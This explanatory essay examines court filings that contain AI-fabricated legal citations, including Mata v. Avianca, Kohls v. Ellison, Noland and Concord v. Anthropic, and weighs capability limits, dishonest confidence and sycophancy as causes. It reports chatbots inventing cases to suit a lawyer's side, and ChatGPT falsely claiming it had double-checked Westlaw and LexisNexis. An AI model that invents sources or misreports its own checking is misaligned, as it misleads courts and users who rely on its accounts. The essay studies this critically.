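# What court filings with fabricated citations reveal about misalignment in professional use

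## What is a fabricated citation, and when would it count as misalignment?

A fabricated citation cites a case, statute or other source of law that does not exist, or gives a name and reference that do not belong together. Lawyers occasionally filed them before chatbots existed. Courts have seen them regularly since 2023, when a lawyer in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* submitted opinions that ChatGPT had invented. By June 2026, a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin held 1,058 US cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

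Courts mostly ask what the filer did wrong. Anyone interested in how AI systems behave will also want to know why the model cited a case that did not exist. It may have been unable to do better. It may have had signs that the case was doubtful but cited it without saying so. Or it may have supplied the case because the user's argument needed one. Only some of these explanations would be misalignment, which means that a model pursues or displays something other than what its developers and users want, as distinct from being unable to do what they want.

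### What a citation does

American courts rely on precedent, meaning that earlier decisions bind or persuade later courts. A lawyer who makes a claim about the law therefore has to cite a decision that supports it. Some judges lack the time to check every citation, and not every client can pay a lawyer to read each case the opponent cites, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina observed in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), after a government lawyer filed a brief with AI-invented quotations. Courts and opposing parties therefore take citations partly on trust, and if nobody checks a false one, a party can lose because of law that no court made.

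The standard American form packs a good deal into one line. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study of how well AI systems detect false citations, take this one apart:

*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

Aves and Shah are the parties. The opinion begins on page 762 of volume 997 of "F.2d", the second series of the Federal Reporter (a reporter is a set of books that publishes court opinions). The passage the lawyer relies on is on page 767; lawyers call that second page number a pincite. The parenthesis gives the court, here the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, and the year. Many decisions also have a number from a commercial database, such as "2019 WL 1396975" from Westlaw (WL).

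The volume, reporter and first page in a citation identify the case, so the name, court and year must match that case. Anyone with access to the right database can easily check a citation, which makes it hard to invent one successfully. One wrong digit leads to a different case or to none.

### What the signature vouches for

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, requires at least one attorney to sign every paper filed in a federal civil case. A party without a lawyer, whom US courts call a "pro se" litigant, must sign personally. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, that its factual contentions have evidentiary support or are likely to get it, and that its legal contentions are "warranted by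 existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. A court that finds a breach may impose a sanction, such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's fees, but no heavier than deterrence requires.

The certificate covers contentions, so it doesn't fit citations well. A lawyer can support a sound legal argument with a fabricated quotation. In *Fivehouse*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found that the lawyer's legal contentions were valid but his quotations were fabricated, so it reprimanded him under its inherent authority instead of Rule 11. In August 2026, a patent lawyer made a related argument before Judge Choe-Groves in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*. He conceded that his AI-drafted brief contained errors but argued that its legal contentions rested on authentic law. The judge only warned him, chiefly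 because he had admitted the errors quickly, and did not endorse his argument.

Some judges think the rule has a gap. The Supreme Court of Florida, in *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), closed it for that state's courts by requiring signers, from June 2026, to represent that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*, asked the federal rules committee to consider similar wording. Under either version, the signer bears the duty, and a finding that the signer broke it does not explain why the model produced the citation.

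### How a model writes a citation

A language model learns by predicting text, and when it writes from memory, it produces a passage piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. Citations are easy to continue plausibly because their form is regular: two names, a number, "F.3d", another number, a court, and a year. Models learn this form early, but the content is close to arbitrary. Nothing about the names Aves and Shah points to the numbers 997 or 762, so a model can supply them reliably only if it has retained the connection.

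Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using birthdays as their example. They prove that a model fitted to its training text, even text free of errors, will produce some falsehoods where the facts follow no pattern. They also prove that the error rate should be at least about the share of such facts that occur exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The result concerns models before the later training that turns them into assistants, and it is about birthdays rather than law reports. It still seems fairly safe to apply it to case law, because famous decisions turn up in thousands of documents while an obscure trial court order may turn up in one.

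A model with retrieval searches a database and answers from what it finds, so it can copy a case's volume and page from a record instead of reconstructing them. When the search succeeds, this should nearly eliminate citations to nonexistent cases. It helps less with misquotes and misdescriptions, which a model can still produce with the right opinion in front of it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools built on retrieval, but those tools are now old and their rates are a poor guide to current ones. Even with retrieval, a model has to guess or abstain when a search finds nothing, and Kalai and colleagues note that the usual way of scoring models still rewards guessing.

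### Five ways for a citation to be wrong

Liu and colleagues sort the faults they found in court filings into five types, not all of which fit the popular shorthand "fake case."

The plainest kind of fabricated citation is to a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a Nevada case, a self-represented plaintiff cited the non-existent "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". This report also counts name mismatches, which join a case name to a reference that belongs to another decision. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.", supposedly from a Pennsylvania appeals court, with a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York.

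In the remaining types, the case is real. The citation may give a wrong page, as in *Fivehouse*, where the government lawyer cited pages 295 and 296 of a Sierra Club decision that ends on page 295. An authority is misrepresented if it is cited for words or a holding it does not contain. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* as recognising courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". This is roughly what the case recognises, but the quoted words are not in it. Misrepresented content is worse than a misquotation because the case does not support the point at all. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a 2007 Pennsylvania decision, for the point that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but nothing like that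 appears in the decision.

One citation can have several faults at once. The Sierra Club reference gave a page that did not exist and a proposition that does not appear in the opinion. People also classify these faults differently. A representative of the database company Lexis described four kinds to UNC Law Library: an invented citation, an invented name on a real but unrelated citation, an invented quotation and an invented holding. The list omits wrong pages, perhaps because people so often get pages wrong without using AI.

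The different faults also require different evidence. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup is enough to detect a missing case or a mismatched name, but detecting a wrong page, a misquotation or a misdescribed holding requires the opinion itself.

All of these types describe the finished citation but not what caused the error. While testing an automatic checker on appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found more than ten mistakes by human authors. One brief gave "216 F.3d 659" instead of 276 F.3d 659, which paired a case name with the wrong reference, presumably because of a typing error. Drawing conclusions about a model's motives, or whatever it has in place of motives, therefore requires knowing more than the type of error it produced.

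### Three explanations

The *capability limit* explanation is that the model lacks the knowledge, or the means of checking, needed to give a correct authority. The *dishonest confidence* explanation is that the model presents an authority as real even though the model contains usable signs that the authority may not be real. The *sycophancy* explanation is that the model shapes its answer to the user's wishes or goal at the expense of truth.

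*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) divides the explanations differently. It distinguishes a statistical account, in which training and scoring produce falsehoods; a computability account, which rests on a proof that no language model can avoid falsehoods on every possible input; and an alignment account, in which models learn from human raters who prefer to be agreed with. The alignment account describes something close to sycophancy. The computability proof has limited bearing on court filings, because it does not show that a model had to answer when asked about a particular case. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it would be useless.

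Ignorance of a case explains why a model cannot give the right reference, but not why it gives a wrong one. The model can nearly always abstain, that is, decline to give an authority when it knows of none or none fits. A capability limit is the whole explanation only if the model lacks the case and also lacks any usable sign that it lacks it. In that situation, no rival aim has displaced what developers and users want, and calling the error "misalignment" explains little.

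In one small demonstration, Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three answers would conclude that the model was guessing, but a sign of uncertainty should count as usable only if the model itself can draw on it within a single answer, and the demonstration doesn't show whether it could. There is some evidence that models can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work in which larger models showed reasonable calibration (a match between how sure a model is and how often it is right) on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If the same holds for case citations, a model that flatly asserts an invented case misstates how sure it is, which is plainly misalignment and can be called dishonest even if the model had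 no plan to deceive.

Sycophancy must be judged carefully in law because a brief is meant to argue for one side. A model that finds the best real cases for that side is doing what the lawyer asked. But if no real authority fits and the model invents one, the citation helps the user's argument only until someone checks it. The user wants cases that hold up when checked, and the developers do not want fabricated ones either. This too is plainly misalignment, even though the model may appear to be following instructions.

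Training makes it hard to tell inability from misalignment. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* on average and abstention earns zero, so a model trained to score well should always guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. A court would probably want a threshold above 90%.

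Human feedback can also encourage fabrication. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes raters who prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so that a plausible fabrication gets a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

A model that guesses for this reason, despite having usable signs that it may be wrong, is misaligned, even if the cause is mundane. One could argue that it does just what its training rewarded and that the fault lies with whoever set the test. Kalai and colleagues do blame the tests, but they reserve the word "aligned" for a model that signals its uncertainty correctly, which seems right. The standard is what developers and users want, rather than what the scoring happened to reward, and nobody who asks for supporting cases wants invented ones.

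The harder case is a model whose training has removed its uncertainty about its answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also describes models that systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. A model that lost its uncertainty through training would be very difficult to distinguish from one that never had any. Its behaviour fits the capability limit, although a bad incentive caused the overconfidence.

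### What each explanation predicts

The three can operate together, even within one answer, so a single invented case will rarely show which were responsible. Changing the conditions can help distinguish them. If the cause is uncertainty the model didn't express, explicitly allowing it to abstain should remove mostly false citations. If the cause is a tendency to please the user, the number of invented cases should depend more on the request. For example, "What have courts held on this point?" should produce fewer than "find me cases that support my client".

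Two of the tests are weaker than they look. Better models know more cases and search more competently, so a falling fabrication rate is expected and does not show that inability was the only cause. A rate that stalls or rises as general ability grows is more informative. Asking the model whether a case is real is a weak test because a false "yes" fits inability and sycophancy equally well. It helps to ask in separate conversations, once as someone who hopes the case exists and once as someone who doubts it.

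| Condition | Capability limit | Dishonest confidence | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improves | Fabrication falls as knowledge and search get better | Fabrication may persist unless training rewards admitting doubt | Fabrication may persist, or grow if training rewards pleasing the user |
| The model may abstain | Little gain: it cannot tell which citations to withhold | Large gain: it withholds mostly the false ones | Some gain, which shrinks when the user presses for support |
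| The request is neutral | About the same rate | About the same rate | Clearly lower rate |
| The user asks whether the case is real | An unreliable answer, whatever the user's tone | Doubt about invented cases more often than about real ones | An answer that follows what the user seems to hope |

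## What was the model asked in the best-documented cases, and what did it answer?

The three explanations predict different behaviour for different requests, so testing them on real filings requires knowing what the user typed, which few case records show. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer gave the court his saved chat history. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, *Noland v. Land of the Free* and *Concord v. Anthropic*, the evidence is how the user later described the request when explaining a mistake to a judge.

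### *Mata v. Avianca*: the prompts

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and in January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss his claim as too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the two-year period. Schwartz worked mainly in state courts and did not know this area of law. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis subscription, and a billing error had cut off federal searches on its cheaper database, Fastcase. So he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

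ChatGPT at the time generated text from what it had learned in training and had no database to search. The brief citing the cases it produced reached the court on March 1, 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the model was from the GPT-3.5 generation.

Schwartz testified that he began with broad questions and then narrowed them. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes the chat history at length. The first prompt was broad in subject but already took a side, telling ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Convention. ChatGPT described the Convention, time limits and the bankruptcy stay (the automatic freeze on lawsuits against a bankrupt company). It said the answer depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, and then said that a bankruptcy filing does toll the period. It cited no cases.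 Even its claim that national law mattered was doubtful, because courts have generally read the Convention as setting one uniform period across countries.

Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support" of the same proposition. ChatGPT replied that several US courts had held this and offered "a few examples", according to *Memorandum of Law by Non-Parties Stephen A. Schwartz* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief that Schwartz's own lawyers filed to oppose sanctions. It gave three cases, each with a citation, a summary and long, very favourable quotations. Schwartz went on to ask it to "show me specific holdings in federal cases", "show me more cases" and "give me some cases" in which the Convention allowed tolling, and according to Castel, "the chatbot complied by making them up."

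*Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes Schwartz asking ChatGPT to show him the court's opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the case that would lead his argument. ChatGPT began its reply with "Certainly!" and supplied what it called a brief excerpt. It did the same for two other invented cases, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* and *Miller v. United Airlines*. Schwartz later said that he should have been more suspicious when he never got a full opinion, but that he took the excerpts for highlights chosen to suit his questions.

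ChatGPT gave two different years for *Varghese*. The excerpt quoted by Maulsby and colleagues has 2009, while a later reply and the filed brief have 2019. Only 2019 fits the volume number. A careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy, but that doesn't show that the model could have used it as a warning.

Better recall of case law would not have helped the model much with these requests. On the day he imposed sanctions, Castel also dismissed Mata's lawsuit, holding that nothing can toll the Convention's two-year limit. Avianca had already told him that Mata cited no existing authority for tolling by bankruptcy. Schwartz was therefore asking for a line of federal cases that probably did not exist, and even a model with a complete record of reported decisions could have done little more than tell him so. That makes *Mata* a purer test of whether a model will abstain than most of the cases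 that followed. Still, GPT-3.5 may have had too little information about this area of law to detect that such cases were missing.

### How Avianca's lawyers caught it

Schwartz wrote the brief from the excerpts, without the full text of any decision ChatGPT had produced. He was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who was, signed the brief without reading any of the cases.

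In a five-page reply on March 15, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they could find did not support Mata's points. They listed seven by name. They had searched for *Varghese* by name, citation and quoted words, and found nothing resembling any of them. They did find a real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but the Supreme Court had decided it in 1996, on appeal from a different circuit, and it did not concern time limits.

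The judge also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. Schwartz printed two of them from Fastcase and went back to ChatGPT for six more. LoDuca stated in his affidavit that the ninth, *Zicherman*, could not be located, although the chat history contains an "excerpt" from it. He attributed the texts to an unnamed "online database". Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, noticed that five of the exhibits were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with the interface's down arrow still visible.

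The supposed opinions made checking easier because each had a docket number, which a court assigns when it opens a case. Avianca's lawyers looked up the numbers for *Varghese* and *Miller* in PACER, the federal courts' online records system, and found different cases. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, told the judge that no party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. On May 4 the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and on May 25 Schwartz admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT.

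Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after Avianca challenged the cases. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a false opinion. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March. A later section discusses why the lawyers didn't check the cases.

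### The invented opinion

*Varghese* looks like a real opinion at a glance. It has a caption, a docket number, a three-judge panel and a named author, Judge Adalberto Jordan. Jordan and one of the other two named judges do sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The third, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on the Fifth, though an asterisk beside his name could suggest that he was visiting, as federal judges sometimes do.

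Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish", and its account of the facts is inconsistent. The opinion opens with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but the plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, whom an airline refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one kind of bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing his case, but a few passages later he is in a different kind. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China. The text breaks off without a conclusion.

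The other opinions contain similar errors. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, supposedly from the federal court in Washington, D.C., confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. *Miller* concerns a real crash, United Airlines Flight 585 in 1991, but refers to a 1992 bankruptcy by the airline of which no public record exists. It also lists Alberto Gonzales, the name of a former US Attorney General, among the defence lawyers.

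Castel traced twelve of the citations inside *Varghese*. In six, the case name and reference do not match. The other six lead to real decisions that do not contain the quoted words or support the point, including one about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct. The model thus produced nonexistent cases, mismatched references and misrepresented authorities in a single text.

Two of the mismatches look like partly remembered citations. The real *Zicherman* is in volume 516 of the Supreme Court's reports, but ChatGPT put its version in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. A real bankruptcy decision, *In re BDC 56 LLC*, is in volume 330 of the Federal Reporter, but ChatGPT put it in volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter. In both, the name and volume number are correct and the rest is wrong. Two examples could be coincidence, but they are what one would expect from a capability limit, where the model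 has retained part of a citation and fills in the rest with something plausible.

Garbled recall does not explain the direction of the errors. A model that merely garbled what it knew should sometimes have produced cases that hurt Mata's position, but the invented holdings that Schwartz used all supported it. This looks like sycophancy, but the wording of the request could also explain it. Schwartz asked for cases in which a court had allowed tolling, and a list of such cases is the most natural continuation, whether or not training had taught the model to please. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the chat history, because Schwartz never asked the neutral question of whether courts had allowed tolling. Experiments that vary the request provide better evidence, and a later section describes them.

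### "Is Varghese a real case"

Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that *Varghese* was real. When he asked for its source, it apologised for earlier confusion and replied that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case "does indeed exist" on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave the same assurance about the other cases.

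Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he put these questions to ChatGPT. In May, Schwartz (2023) told the court in *Affidavit* that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", and attached the screenshots, which implied that he had relied on the answers. In June he swore that he had asked only after the order of May 4, when he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). The brief by Maulsby and colleagues contains both versions. In one passage he asks in order to show how far ChatGPT would go to mislead him, and in another he sees no need to doubt its assurance. The screenshots carry no date that would settle when he asked, and Castel treated the shifting accounts as further evidence of bad faith.

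The timing of the questions also matters, because a sycophantic model should answer a hopeful lawyer and a suspicious one differently. The wording of at least one question, "are the other cases you provided fake", suggests Schwartz suspected they were, but ChatGPT did not say so. That counts a little against sycophancy and fits better with a model that keeps its answers consistent with what it has already written. The evidence is weak, because nobody asked the questions in a fresh conversation.

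ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked is odder than the false cases. Willison, a software developer, pointed out that ChatGPT could not check anything. He thought it produced the phrase because people often say they have double-checked when asked if they are sure. If so, the statement did not come from a gap in the model's legal knowledge. ChatGPT gave a false account of its own conduct, which neither developers nor users want, and this made the false citation more convincing. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had any usable sign that the account was false, and GPT-3.5 may not have represented its own abilities accurately.

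Willison also tried to reproduce the exchange on May 27, 2023. He gave ChatGPT 3.5 the full citation and asked for a complete summary of *Varghese*. Sometimes it wrote a realistic one, and sometimes it apologised and said it could find no information about the case. Those apologies are the best hint in the affair that the model's answers depended on something besides the user's wishes. But Willison did not try real cases for comparison, so the model may have apologised for those too, and OpenAI may have changed the model since February. He found it so hard to get a full fake opinion without obvious warnings that he wondered whether the April exhibits were a deliberate cover-up. The judge made the narrower finding that Schwartz knew facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* and *Zicherman* did not exist, and avoided confirming it.

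### *Kohls v. Ellison*: a placeholder that became a citation

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, an expert witness obtained false citations that he said he never meant to request. Minnesota had restricted the use of deepfakes, realistic AI-generated imitations of real people, to harm political candidates or influence elections. Two plaintiffs challenged the law on free speech grounds. To defend it, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed a declaration in November 2024 by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

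Hancock explained himself in a second sworn declaration, quoted in Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations*. He had outlined his points in Microsoft Word and pasted two lists of them into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with an instruction like "draft a short paragraph based on the following points". In one list, he wrote that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos, and that such videos draw on several senses and exploit people's tendency to believe what they see. In the other, he wrote that people struggle to identify deepfakes even when told about them, and that social media makes the problem worse. Each list ended with "[cite]", his reminder to add a reference later.

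GPT-4o wrote the paragraphs and put a citation where each reminder had been. Hancock believes it "must have interpreted my note to myself as a command". He pasted the text back into Word and edited it, but the markers that would have prompted him to add the right references were gone. He normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but did not do so here.

The plaintiffs' lawyers found the fabrication and raised it in a motion to exclude Hancock's evidence. In its January 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that Hancock had not meant to cite fake sources and called his explanation plausible. It excluded his declaration anyway, because he had signed it under penalty of perjury. The court also refused to let the attorney general substitute a corrected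 declaration, but it imposed no fine.

The prompts in this case are reconstructions, because Hancock wrote that he could not remember exactly what he had typed and was giving "something like" it. Bednarz, Seaton and colleagues (2024), in *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion*, replied that he had no reason to rely on memory, since ChatGPT keeps a chat history that would show his queries and how much he had edited the output. They asked the attorney general to have him preserve that history and learned only that their request had gone to Hancock's lawyer. As his opponents, they had reason to make the gap look suspicious, but they were right about what the history would have shown. The court's order relies on Hancock's account and does not mention the history.

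If the account is accurate, the model's inability explains more in *Kohls* than in *Mata*. Hancock said that correct references existed for both paragraphs and that he knew the articles well. He had co-written one of them. A model with better recall of the research, or with a working search tool, could have supplied those references.

Abstaining was also unusually easy. GPT-4o could have copied "[cite]" into its answer, leaving the gap visible without refusing, apologising or spoiling the paragraph. Reading the marker as an instruction was reasonable enough, since many people would use it as one. The case cannot show whether the model had any sign that the two articles it cited were doubtful.

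Hancock's lists were also one-sided, though less so than the request in *Mata*, because they stated the conclusions first and left the support for later. Bednarz and colleagues argue that even his corrected reference for the first paragraph fails to back the claim, because the article reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. Hancock reads the same article as explaining why people may trust misleading video more than words. If his opponents are right, the model was looking for a source for a claim that the literature did not quite support, which is closer to Schwartz's request than it first appears.

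### *Noland* and *Concord*: requests to edit and to format

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment dispute, the lawyer told the California Court of Appeal that he had drafted his appeal briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing rather than to find cases, and run the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the final text before filing it. The court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words, and a few did not exist. The court fined him $10,000. It awarded the opposing side no fees, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the problem until the court raised it.

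It is harder to tell what ChatGPT did in *Noland* than in *Mata*. Working out which quotations it added would require the draft before editing, the edited text and the exact instruction, and a lawyer's general description of the request is not enough. If that description is right, nobody pressed the model for support. It was polishing a legal argument, and may have added quotations because such arguments usually contain them. An editor without access to the opinions should have left the quotations alone or marked them for checking. This would again be a failure to abstain, but the user's wishes had less to do with it, except in the broad sense that every advocate wants a stronger brief.

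The request in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025) was even less like a demand for helpful cases. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over song lyrics. One of Anthropic's data scientists submitted a declaration on how large a sample of user conversations the parties needed, and it cited an article in a statistics journal. The publishers' lawyers told the court that no such article existed. A lawyer for Anthropic explained in a sworn declaration that colleagues had found the real article and that she had given Claude a link to it and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and a manual check missed the error. The court struck part of the data scientist's declaration.

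Sycophancy explains almost nothing about the error in *Concord*. The article existed, the user already had it, and a correct title would have served her at least as well as a false one. A capability limit is the obvious candidate. If Claude could not open the link, it had only the address and had to guess the rest of the citation. But in that case it had good reason to know that it had not read the article, and it could have said so. If it could open the page, it failed to copy the details correctly, which is a different sort of inability. The lawyer's account does not establish which happened, so we cannot tell from it whether Claude stated as fact something it had grounds to doubt.

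In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 case in the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, the tool was a legal research product rather than a general chatbot. Such products normally use retrieval, so lack of information is a weaker excuse for an invented case. In a New Mexico murder appeal the same year, the fabrications included witnesses. A model can get information about a trial's witnesses only from the trial record, and without the record it should have left them out.

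### Sorting the cases by request

Four of the six cases can be grouped by what the user asked the model to do. The exceptions are *Farris* and the New Mexico appeal, because we can't tell what the user asked from the type of tool in the first or the type of error in the second.

| Kind of request | Case | Evidence of the request | Explanation it fits best | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
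| Find support for one side | *Mata* | Saved chat history | Sycophancy for the direction of the holdings, a capability limit for the garbled details | A wish to please from a literal continuation of a one-sided prompt |
| Draft a paragraph, with a gap for a source | *Kohls* | The expert's memory | A capability limit, with a failure to abstain | Honest ignorance from unspoken doubt |
| Improve a draft | *Noland* | The lawyer's description | A capability limit or dishonest confidence | One from the other, and the model's changes from the lawyer's own text |
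| Format a known source | *Concord* | A lawyer's sworn description | A capability limit | A failure to open the link from an error in copying, and either from unspoken doubt |

Sycophancy is a strong explanation for only one row of the table. Models don't invent sources solely because users press for them, since a request to format a citation also led to fabrication. Pressure may well make fabrication more frequent or determine how an invented case is decided.

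Dishonest confidence is the hardest of the three to confirm or exclude. No user in *Mata*, *Kohls* or *Concord* reported a warning with the false citations, but a warning could be missing whether or not the model was uncertain. Telling which was the case requires repeating the same request, with real sources mixed in among the false ones. Willison's experiment with *Varghese* was a small step in that direction, possible only because the court papers gave him the citation to type in.

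## How are fabricated citations caught, and which ones slip through?

A fabricated citation is caught only if someone looks it up. In *Mata*, *Kohls* and *Concord*, opposing counsel did so, and in *Noland* the court did. Software can now do part of this checking. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many fabrications each route catches, and the famous cases are a poor guide to the proportions, because an opponent who finds an invented case usually files a motion about it, while a clerk who finds one may just disregard it.

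### Opposing lawyers

Opposing lawyers are well placed to catch an invented case, because they have to answer it and their client gains if it is fake. They can search for it by citation, name and quoted words, as Avianca's lawyers did in *Mata*.

In *Prososki v. Regan* (2026), a divorce appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court found 20 problem authorities in one brief. The husband's lawyer filed the brief on July 31, 2025. On August 26 the wife asked the court to strike it, and her motion included a chart of false citations. The court then went through the brief itself. Four of the 20 authorities were cases that do not exist, and six had incorrect references. The other ten were real cases, statutes and court rules with correct references, but the brief either invented quotations from them or cited them for points they do not support.

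Checking only whether each reference led to the named authority would therefore have cleared half the list. The brief quoted *Simons v. Simons* on a party's right to know what issues the other side is raising. The reference is correct, but the quoted sentence is not in *Simons*, and the court could not find it anywhere else in Nebraska case law. The brief also cited *Kennedy v. Kennedy*, a real, unpublished 2019 decision, but gave it the wrong reference and a long quotation it does not contain. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a case and might have stopped there.

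An opponent needs time and access to a database to catch a fabricated citation, and self-represented litigants often have neither. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' records system charges by the page and that commercial databases can bill up to $100 for a query. They contrast this with Canada, where the free site CanLII has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore describe checking that a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII".

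Opponents who do have lawyers also miss fabrications, and courts have begun to hold it against them. In *Noland*, the court awarded the opposing side no fees, partly because its lawyers had missed the fabrications. The California Court of Appeal went further in *Campos and Munoz* (2026), according to a summary in Reason's blog archive *AI in Court*. One side cited nonexistent cases in the trial court, and the other side's lawyer did not notice and submitted a proposed order citing the same cases. When the side that had missed the fabrications appealed, the court held that it had forfeited its right to challenge the decision. This is hard on a client who didn't invent the cases and couldn't have been expected to check them, but it gives lawyers a strong reason to read what the other side cites.

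The safeguard is weakest when both sides use AI carelessly. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in a Mississippi federal court, both sides filed fabricated citations.

### Judges and clerks

Judges sometimes know the law well enough to suspect a citation before checking it. Dickerson (2026), in *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing*, describes West Virginia's Supreme Court justices confronting a lawyer about misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points. Syllabus points are the numbered statements of law that open that court's opinions, so the lawyer had presumably attributed invented law to the court hearing the case.

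Few false citations are so easy for a judge to recognise. Liu and colleagues cite several decisions in which courts say they are badly placed to do the checking that filers skipped. One remedy is to make the filer supply the opinions. According to Reason, a Texas appeals court upheld an order requiring a litigant who had cited "fictional authority" to include all cited authorities in future filings. This makes an invented case harder to hide, but it isn't foolproof. When the judge in *Mata* demanded copies, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated text for the invented opinions.

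### Invented cases in court orders

In many American courts, a lawyer for one side drafts the order and the judge signs it. A fabricated case in the draft then becomes part of a judicial decision, which later readers have more reason to trust than a brief.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial court refused to reopen a divorce, relying on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. When the wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, he responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were false, including one supporting a request that the wife pay his fees. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. Georgia's highest court later dealt with AI fabrications in another trial court's order, this one involving an assistant district attorney. It advised trial courts, as quoted in Reason, to "carefully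 review proposed orders" on the understanding that AI may have helped write them.

Errors can also start in the judge's own office. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases questioned them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties and misquoted the law. In October, the judges told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT and one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

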